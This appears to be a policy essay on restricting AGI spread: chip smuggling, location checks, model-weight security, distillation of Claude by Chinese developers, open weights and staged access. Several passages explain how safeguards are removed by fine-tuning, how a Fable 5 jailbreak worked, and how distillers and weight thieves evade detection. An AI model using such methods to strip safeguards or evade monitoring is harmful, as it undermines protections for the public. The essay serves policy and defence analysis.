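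On November 23, 2026, more than a year after the inspection, the United States put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List. Anyone sending them items covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny notes in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) that the decision cites a significant risk of diversion but contains no finding that any took place.

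In a prepared statement to House committees on December 1, Jensen Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After 11 hours of questions, he agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). The committee's Republican majority said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or what checks it had made.

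Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. According to McGuire, Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025 and denied knowing at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but did not get a number.

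Records or detailed reporting support the change of ownership, the large orders and Alibaba's deposits. The allegation that Megaspeed sent chips into China remains unproven, and the company denies it. Reuters found no evidence of such shipments in the documents it reviewed, which do not identify who used the computing power. By November 11, 2026, prosecutors had reportedly charged neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia. Investigators have not publicly established whether Nvidia knew who was behind its customer.

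If the chips stayed in South-East Asia and Alibaba rented them, much of the business may have been legal at the time. Morrison Foerster's lawyers think some of the government's new claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal can be contested. But Alibaba would still have gained the use of chips it was not allowed to buy, so the gap in the law may have undermined efforts to keep compute scarce as much as any crime did.

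### How many chips are smuggled?

Documented cases of restricted AI chips reaching China are small, while estimates of the total are large and vague. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. The Wire China used court documents to describe a case in which a company called Hao Global bought H100 boards from Lenovo by claiming that they were for an American customer. The boards went from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong, and the real buyer was in Shenzhen.

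The widest estimate in the table comes from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

| Evidence | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes (C4ADS) | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, $1.7 million |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia (C4ADS) | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million |
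| Hao Global's first purchase (The Wire China) | October 2024 | 60 boards for up to 480 chips, $10.8 million |
| Six US criminal investigations (Department of Justice) | Since January 2025 | 17 defendants, allegedly billions of dollars |
| Grunewald and Fist's estimate of all smuggling | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 |

C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the total, because they include only chips named in the documents it found. It cites reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, over 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. Hao Global paid about $22,500 per chip for bare boards, and the systems in Megaspeed's contracts would come to about $48,000 per chip if they were 72-chip racks. At these prices, $4.6 billion would buy roughly 95,000 to 205,000 chips. They would add nothing to the smuggling total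 if they all stayed in the data centres for which Megaspeed declared them, but if they all went to China, Megaspeed's imports over those years would equal between about two thirds and one and a half times the median estimate for 2024.

American officials approved 879,000 chips for China, about six times that median. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and types of chip, but it suggests that a change in licensing policy can matter more than years of enforcement.

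### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could help an inspector who has records of sales but cannot visit every data centre. Brass and Aarne proposed one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024):

1. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that never leaves it.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
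4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply to a message within 5 milliseconds, the signals travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the fast reply proves that the chip is not there.

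A slow reply proves much less, because network delays can make a nearby chip look distant. A chip that does not reply may have gone to China, broken down or lost its connection, so inspectors would have to treat persistent silence as a reason to visit. They would also need trusted servers close to the chips, especially near borders, where a reply within a few milliseconds could come from either side.

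The method works only if nobody can extract the key from a chip and use it elsewhere. A government with a good laboratory might be able to extract keys, but doing this for thousands of chips would cost much more than forging a customs form. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it or for what, so a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rented would pass every check. But if Megaspeed's servers had moved to China, regular checks could have revealed it within days and given investigators the number that Huang could not provide.

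Location checks are the most mature control that could be built into chips. In 2025, Nvidia developed software that can estimate where its chips are, but made installing it optional. A voluntary system helps honest owners track their equipment, but smugglers will not install it. Even a legal requirement would do little about the many chips already sold, unless their existing security features allow a reliable check.

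Engineers have proposed stronger controls. One design would disable a chip unless its owner regularly renewed a digital licence, so a stolen chip would eventually stop working. Another would restrict how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer could run models but not connect thousands of chips to train one. A third would make chips keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs. These designs are much less proven than location checks, and none has yet been shown to withstand tampering by a state that physically possesses the chips.

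They could also drive customers away from American companies. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor. Nvidia denied it and argued that any built-in off switch would help hackers. This objection is stronger against remote shutdown, where a flaw might let an enemy disable every data centre at once, than against a location check, which can only report where a chip is.

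### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The behaviour of Chinese companies is good evidence that the controls constrain them. Reuters reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in South-East Asia. Alibaba would have had little reason to do this if it could get enough chips of similar quality at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

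The effect of chip controls on AI capability is harder to establish. Chinese models have stayed several months behind the leading American models since 2023, and US senators cited estimates of six to nine months in November 2026. This steady gap could mean that the controls had no effect or that they stopped Chinese companies from catching up, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

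The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If leading developers in each country had compute in the same proportion, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a Chinese developer would be about 13 months behind even if it learned every new method immediately. If algorithms cut it threefold a year, the lag would be about 21 months. Most measured gaps between American and Chinese models are shorter than either figure. Chinese companies have probably made up part of the difference by concentrating their chips on a few projects, renting chips abroad and distilling American models. Estimates of compute by country may also miss smuggled chips.

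By the same reasoning, if better enforcement cut off smuggled chips that made up a quarter of a developer's compute, it would delay the developer by about two months at the sixfold rate. If smuggled and rented chips together made up half, cutting off both would delay it by nearly five months. This could help defenders who need a few months to repair software, but it is not enough to keep a determined great power from AGI for long.

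Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that they push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling China American chips would keep it dependent on American technology. Chinese chipmakers have benefited from customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best products. China's government launched a third national chip fund, worth about $47 billion, in 2024. But it had started the first in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, so it would probably have sought independence anyway.

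Chinese production has also been a weak substitute so far. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Officials have since approved more than four times as many American chips for China. Restricting chips while still selling the machines that make them risks creating both the demand for a Chinese industry and the means to build it. This is the main argument for the MATCH Act, although banning ASML's machines would encourage Chinese toolmakers just as the chip ban encouraged Huawei.

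In Sytsma's simulations at RAND, a follower's controls did little to hold back a leader once AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States has the easier task of preserving a lead, but it would face a similar difficulty if a Chinese developer already had enough chips to automate its research.

### Why compute thresholds age

Some laws use training compute to decide which AI models need special attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California and New York adopted the same figure for their frontier AI laws, while the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts,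 when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

When Biden signed the order, the higher threshold was meant to catch models more powerful than any then available. Three years later, a company could build one of the world's best models without reaching it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

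Rapid progress in algorithms should have this effect. At a sixfold yearly gain, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in late 2026. A threshold that low would cover many ordinary models whose developers pose no special danger. Even the European threshold may miss strong models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 in early 2026, would fall below it if the speculative estimates of the two models' training compute are right.

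Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Regulators therefore cannot rely on outside estimates to determine who has crossed a compute threshold, and would need access to developers' records.

The November 2026 limit on rented chips has the same weakness. At the sixfold rate, the Commerce Department would have to lower the limit from 750 H100s to about 125 by November 2027, and to about 20 a year later, to keep the same abilities out of reach.

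Limits on a country's total supply of chips should stay useful for longer, because the final training run uses only part of the compute a developer needs. A small training run may depend on a lot of earlier work on other chips. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with few chips would therefore find it hard to lead, even if it could soon reproduce what the leaders had done.

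Regulators could replace compute thresholds with tests of what a model can do to decide which models are dangerous. These tests would not become outdated just because training required less compute. But they can't begin until training has produced a model to test, and by then its weights could be stolen.

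## Can trained models be kept from being stolen, copied or given away?

Chip controls do little to stop a rival that can take or copy a finished model instead of training one from scratch. The rival could steal the weights, train a cheaper model on the answers the original gives to customers, or wait for a developer to publish the weights. Each route needs its own defences, because even if a developer guards its data centres very well, a rival can still copy much of a model's ability through customer accounts.

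### What a thief gets

Training a leading model takes chips, data, skilled staff and many failed experiments, and the weights contain the result of that work. A 2024 RAND report on securing weights, led by Sella Nevo, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the network. RAND thought the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. It estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. At that rate, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

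The developer cannot switch off a stolen copy or see what anyone does with it. But the copy becomes outdated as the developer releases newer models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a thief would have had to break in again within months to keep up.

Large files are harder to steal unnoticed. Two terabytes of weights would take almost two days to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If the hardware allowed only 10 gigabytes a day to leave, sending them would take 200 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. They are difficult to apply because a model has to send answers to its customers. A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends about four terabytes, twice the size of the weights, so a patient thief might hide the weights in ordinary traffic.

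As of 2024, RAND counted one or perhaps two permanent leaks of leading models. Neither required a sophisticated break-in, because both companies had given the files to outsiders they trusted. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

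### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with guns. It then defined five security levels based on the attackers each one should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Two-step logins, regular software updates |
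| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations to which a top state gives highest priority | A completely isolated network for weights that are not serving customers |

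Moving from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal because a company at SL2 has little protection against its own employees. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Developers rarely say which of these levels they have reached. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That aim roughly matches SL3, though Anthropic did not promise to stop every insider. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have met such targets.

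Some evidence suggests that the leaders are not satisfied with their own security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to improve security and alignment.

### Stopping criminals and stopping a major state

RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises so fast because stronger attackers are more likely to get through each layer. Suppose criminals have a 20% chance of getting through any one layer and a major state has a 70% chance. The criminals would get through two layers only 4% of the time, but the state would 49% of the time. With eight layers, the state's chance falls to about 6%. If it tried ten times, it would still have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

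These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but a bribed administrator or a flawed chip might defeat several at once. RAND also warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, eight layers of software security would do little to stop an employee from walking out with the disk that holds the model.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not think standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed widely about what would work. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation.

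A company can reach SL3 largely by spending money and inconveniencing its staff. To approach SL5, it would have to rethink its data centres, limit itself to very few suppliers of software and hardware, and leave some faults in its service unrepaired rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network. These measures would be a heavy burden for a business with a billion users. They would be easier for a government project with a few hundred users, but such a project would give up most of the revenue that pays for commercial AI.

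AI has probably made RAND's original distinction between the abilities of criminals and states less reliable. RAND assumed that mainly the strongest states would have a large supply of unknown software flaws to exploit. Since then, Anthropic's partners have used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws, and anyone with enough chips can now get similar abilities from GLM-5.3. A company that could stop criminals in 2024 may need stronger defences to stop them now, though it can use the same kind of AI to find flaws in its own software before they do.

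Security that stops criminals but not major states, such as SL3, is still valuable because it prevents the thefts that could spread a model most widely. A criminal group might sell the weights to anyone who paid, and an idealistic employee might post them online. A government that stole an AGI would have good reason to keep it secret, so the theft might add only one holder. But SL3 would do little to preserve a lead over China.

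### Why research methods leak more easily

Weights are easier to protect than the knowledge of how to make them. A description of a new training method might fill 50 kilobytes, which is 40 million times smaller than two terabytes of weights. An engineer can memorise the description and repeat it in conversation, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent.

More people also need to know how a model is designed than need to read its weights. RAND points out that researchers must know a model's architecture to improve it and engineers must know it to make the model run efficiently, whereas most people who work with the weights never need to read the files. A company can therefore have staff use the weights through software that doesn't give them the files, but it can't withhold ideas from the staff who work on them.

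When AI researchers change jobs, they take what they know with them. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor. Companies can still sue over stolen documents, but a researcher who remembers that an approach failed can save a new employer months of work without taking anything a court could easily identify. Dividing a project so that few people understand all of it would reduce the damage but slow research.

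At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a leaked method that halves the compute needed saves a follower about five months. Unlike stolen weights, it also helps with every later model until a better method replaces it. The follower still has to train a model, so chip controls remain useful against leaked methods in a way they are not against stolen weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

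Distillation requires no break-in. A developer uses a strong model, called the teacher, to train another model, called the student:

1. The developer of the student gets access to the teacher, through its own account or through a reseller.
2. It sends the teacher thousands or millions of prompts that exercise a chosen ability, such as repairing software.
3. It discards poor answers, for instance by running the teacher's code to see whether it works.
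4. It trains the student to produce the remaining answers.
5. It may also have the teacher write new tasks or grade the student's attempts, so that the student can improve by trial and error.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ ln *q*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* in the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives that token after seeing the prompt and the answer so far. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the total. Once training has raised the probability to 80%, the token adds only 0.22. Over many examples, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

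AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling another company's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Fortune (2026) covered the accusation as part of a wider argument over what counts as theft and what is standard industry practice.

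| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tools, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might reach. The operation would also have been cheap. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long, the 16 million answers would total 32 billion tokens. Even at the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic later charged for its much stronger Fable 5, they would have cost $1.6 million, about 2% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

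Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. This produces a substitute for the model's real reasoning, which developers often hide to make copying harder.

### How much did the copying help?

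US security agencies made broader accusations in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies, and says the models they copied include variants of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. They say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has made their development much faster and cheaper.

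There is good evidence that copying happened. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched data from others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. There is weaker evidence for how much the copying contributed. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 0.3 billion tokens, while DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. But a small number of good examples can matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek showed this with its own models in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples to give much smaller models strong reasoning skills. The agencies' findings also cover more teacher models and a longer period than Anthropic's.

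The agencies' document lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions of those models. The document's list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download.

The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only a few days in June 2026 before Anthropic withdrew it. It returned on July 1, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that same month. If the agencies are right, a follower can make use of a new model within weeks.

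Distillation doesn't fully copy a model. The student picks up the abilities its developer asked the teacher about, so it may do well on coding tests but poorly on other tasks, as Kimi K3 did on hacking. The developer also learns nothing directly about how the teacher was made. Distillation requires a capable student to start with, which takes chips to train, and the trial-and-error stage takes more. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues on these grounds that distillation makes the controls more important.

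The copy is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards either. Anthropic worries that dangerous abilities will spread without those safeguards, especially if the copy's developer publishes the weights.

Outsiders need access to a model to distil it, so a developer that uses its best model only for its own research is safe from distillation until it releases the model. If leaders come to rely on unreleased models to improve their AI, distillation will help followers less than it does now.

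### Defences against distillation

Developers look for the patterns that distillation leaves, such as thousands of similar prompts from accounts that share a method of payment. These accounts are hard to find among millions of honest ones. Suppose 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts are fraudulent. A detector that catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 23,000 fraudulent accounts and 100,000 honest ones.

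A company that banned everyone flagged would lose a lot of business. When Fable 5's detectors flag possible distillation, Anthropic takes the milder step of having an older, weaker model answer instead, and tells the user about the switch. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to make them less useful for training. That would be harder for the distiller to notice, but would also give some honest customers worse answers without their knowledge. The agencies say the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive for signs of such countermeasures.

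Banning accounts has limited effect because resellers quickly replace them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers. The agencies describe a grey market of such resellers, known as "transfer stations", and say developers also share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. They want AI companies and cloud providers to compare records, since a campaign spread across several services may look harmless on each.

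Even perfect detection would not stop a developer from buying conversations that genuine customers had with the teacher model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to block than direct attacks. Martindale also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Defences can probably make distillation slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to end it while the best models are on sale to the public.

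### Why publishing weights is final

A developer that publishes weights gives up all of these defences. People can copy the files to any number of computers within hours, and deleting the original does not remove those copies. If somebody later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, the developer can warn people but cannot withdraw the model.

A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot make users keep the safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals, and anyone with the weights can train it on examples of compliance instead. This takes far less effort than the original training because it only has to change when the model uses knowledge it already has. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's customisation service,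 which OpenAI could monitor and restrict, but nobody can restrict what people do with weights on their own machines.

Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which are AI systems that examine requests and block dangerous ones. Anyone with a stolen or published copy of the model could run it without the classifiers.

Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist tampering, for example by training them against simulated attacks so that later training takes longer to restore the dangerous ability. In work presented in 2025, Qi and colleagues tested such defences and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A developer that tests too few attacks may therefore wrongly believe that its safeguard is durable.

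A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, over ten times more than earlier defences, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

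The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. A well-funded attacker could also train them for longer. Filtering suits narrow bodies of knowledge better than general skills, since a model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at finding its flaws. Gaps in an AGI's training data would give little lasting protection if it could learn a new field from textbooks.

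Before releasing open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI tested the risk by training one of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than o3, a closed model OpenAI already sold. This kind of test gives a developer a better idea of how dangerous a model could become before a release that can't be undone, but it doesn't make the model harder to misuse.

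Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to expect published safeguards to hold. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts, even though the model's abilities made strong safeguards especially important.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights can point to clear benefits for researchers, who can look inside a model, change it, and repeat one another's experiments on exactly the same version. Ho and colleagues, for example, needed Meta's Llama models to estimate how fast algorithms improve. *Deep Ignorance* would have been much less useful if its developers had not released their models for others to attack.

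Releasing a model openly also increases competition, because anyone with the hardware can offer it, and prices then tend to fall towards the cost of running it. In AISI's simulated network attack, for example, an attempt with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost a small fraction of what an attempt with a leading closed model did. The closed model was more capable, but many customers don't need the most capable model.

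For many governments and companies, independence may be the strongest argument for downloadable weights. On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off every customer from Fable 5 within hours. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Germany that had built its systems around the model would have had no say. With downloaded weights, it could have continued using the model while keeping its patients' or customers' records on its own computers.

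These benefits have to be weighed against the risk that a single release makes a catastrophic ability permanently available to everyone. A release adds little to that risk if an equally capable open-weight model can already be downloaded, but the first such release ends whatever time defenders had left to prepare. Preventing it requires nearly every capable developer to hold back. If ten developers can build such a model, and each is independently 90% likely to hold it back for a year, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%.

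Whether a model's weights are public is also a poor guide to whether it would help a hostile government. In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that publishing the weights makes no difference to an authoritarian state seeking military superiority, and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. A ban on publishing weights would therefore do far more to keep AGI from criminals and small groups than to restrain a state that can build its own.

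For most models available today, openness has immediate benefits and the worst harms have not happened. The balance changes once a model can do severe damage that defenders cannot quickly prevent. A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached that point can wait and publish it later, but cannot take it back after publishing.

### Staged access in 2026

Staged access is a compromise between publishing a model and keeping it private. Meta's LLaMA leak shows why it matters that the developer keeps the weights. If a vetted user of a closed model turns out to be dishonest, the developer can close the account, and the user is left without a copy of the model.

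Anthropic's Mythos models are the fullest example so far.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview to find and repair software flaws |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| Early June | Everyone gets Fable 5; vetted organisations get Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed |
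| June 12 | Nobody, after the US government's order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public with an additional safeguard |
| November 9 | Everyone gets Fable 5.2; vetted defenders and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it thought the software industry needed time to prepare. The programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the model's first users, favoured organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

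The programme cannot stay small and still protect everyone. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced tools for defence. If each approved organisation has an independent 0.5% chance a year of letting a criminal use its account, the yearly chance of at least one case is 22% with 50 organisations, 63% with 200, and almost 100% with 100,000. The criminal would get temporary use of the model rather than its weights, so monitoring can limit the damage. Anthropic therefore stores all inputs and outputs of its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Some business customers dislike this condition, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system that would monitor data stored by the customer.

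Fable 5 offered the public the same underlying model, with classifiers to block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic reported that in more than 1,000 hours, outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short test. The safeguards also hindered legitimate work, because Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to an older model. Only about a week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either.

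The US government soon decided that the safeguards were inadequate. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the Commerce Department cited undefined security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company responded by disabling both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge the dispute well. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back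 with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that when Fable 5 returned, a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, so Anthropic also has to detect and stop repeated attempts.

In this episode, central control let the government quickly stop, within hours, the use of a model it considered dangerous, which it could not have done if the weights had been published. It also let the government disrupt customers around the world over a danger that may have been minor.

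By November, access to the Mythos line had become more routine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply through one programme for cybersecurity and another for biomedical research. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, but its users need approval. Developers can restrict dangerous results even more tightly, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they withheld their methods for attacking encryption from everyone.

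The restrictions gave defenders only limited time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 gave the public similar abilities even sooner, about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a test of complex cyberattacks and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, but the scores are only roughly comparable because each company used its own set of tasks.

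Anthropic's own cheaper models are catching up as well. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the same test, higher than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to vetted organisations. Each new generation thus brings abilities that once justified tight restrictions into ordinary products, where only the safeguards keep the public from using them.

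## Could states agree to limit who builds AGI, and check compliance?

Through export controls and staged access, a government or company can restrict its own products, but not those of a rival that has its own chips and models. Lasting limits on the number of AGI holders would therefore need an agreement between states, above all the United States and China.

### A club, a pause or a joint project

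States could make three kinds of agreement. In a closed club, the states that already have AGI keep it and work together to stop others from getting it. In a pause, nobody builds it, including the leaders. In a joint project, states build it together and share control of it.

| Bargain | Who gains most | Who gives something up | What could hold it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed club | Existing holders, and anyone who fears reckless ones | Outsiders, who forgo a source of wealth and power | Control of the chip supply, and benefits for outsiders who comply |
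| Pause | Countries that are behind, and everyone if AGI would escape control | The leader, which loses its lead; everyone waits longer for the benefits | Fear of the alternative, and inspections that both sides trust |
| Joint project | Countries that could not build AGI alone | The leader, which shares its secrets | Joint ownership, and a ban on national projects |

The club is the easiest option for great powers to accept, because none of them has to stop developing AGI, but they would still be racing each other. It can also still work if some states cheat, as long as its members stay well ahead of them. A pause is much more fragile, because a single secret project could overtake everyone who had stopped.

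The best argument that rivals would cooperate comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. Their plan relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers, but they think all states have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. An engineered virus would kill Americans and Chinese alike, so neither government gains if a terrorist group learns to make one. They want states to track advanced chips, protect model weights, and get AI companies to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens. Each government could do most of this at home, without letting foreign inspectors near its military.

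This argument is stronger for biology than for hacking, since some governments tolerate or employ criminals who attack rival states' computers. A ban on releasing dangerous models would also hurt China's leading developers, which publish their weights, more than American companies that sell access to closed models.

### What the nuclear record shows

The closest precedent for a joint project is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations' new atomic energy commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

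The Soviet Union instead wanted the bombs destroyed before controls were negotiated. It also objected to intrusive inspections and to losing its veto in an organisation where the United States had far more allies. Above all, it was already working on its own bomb. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to stop, while the Americans would still have known how to build one. The commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

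The same dispute over timing would arise with AI. The leading state would want reliable checks in place before it gave up its lead, but a state behind it would not want to open its laboratories to inspectors until that lead was gone.

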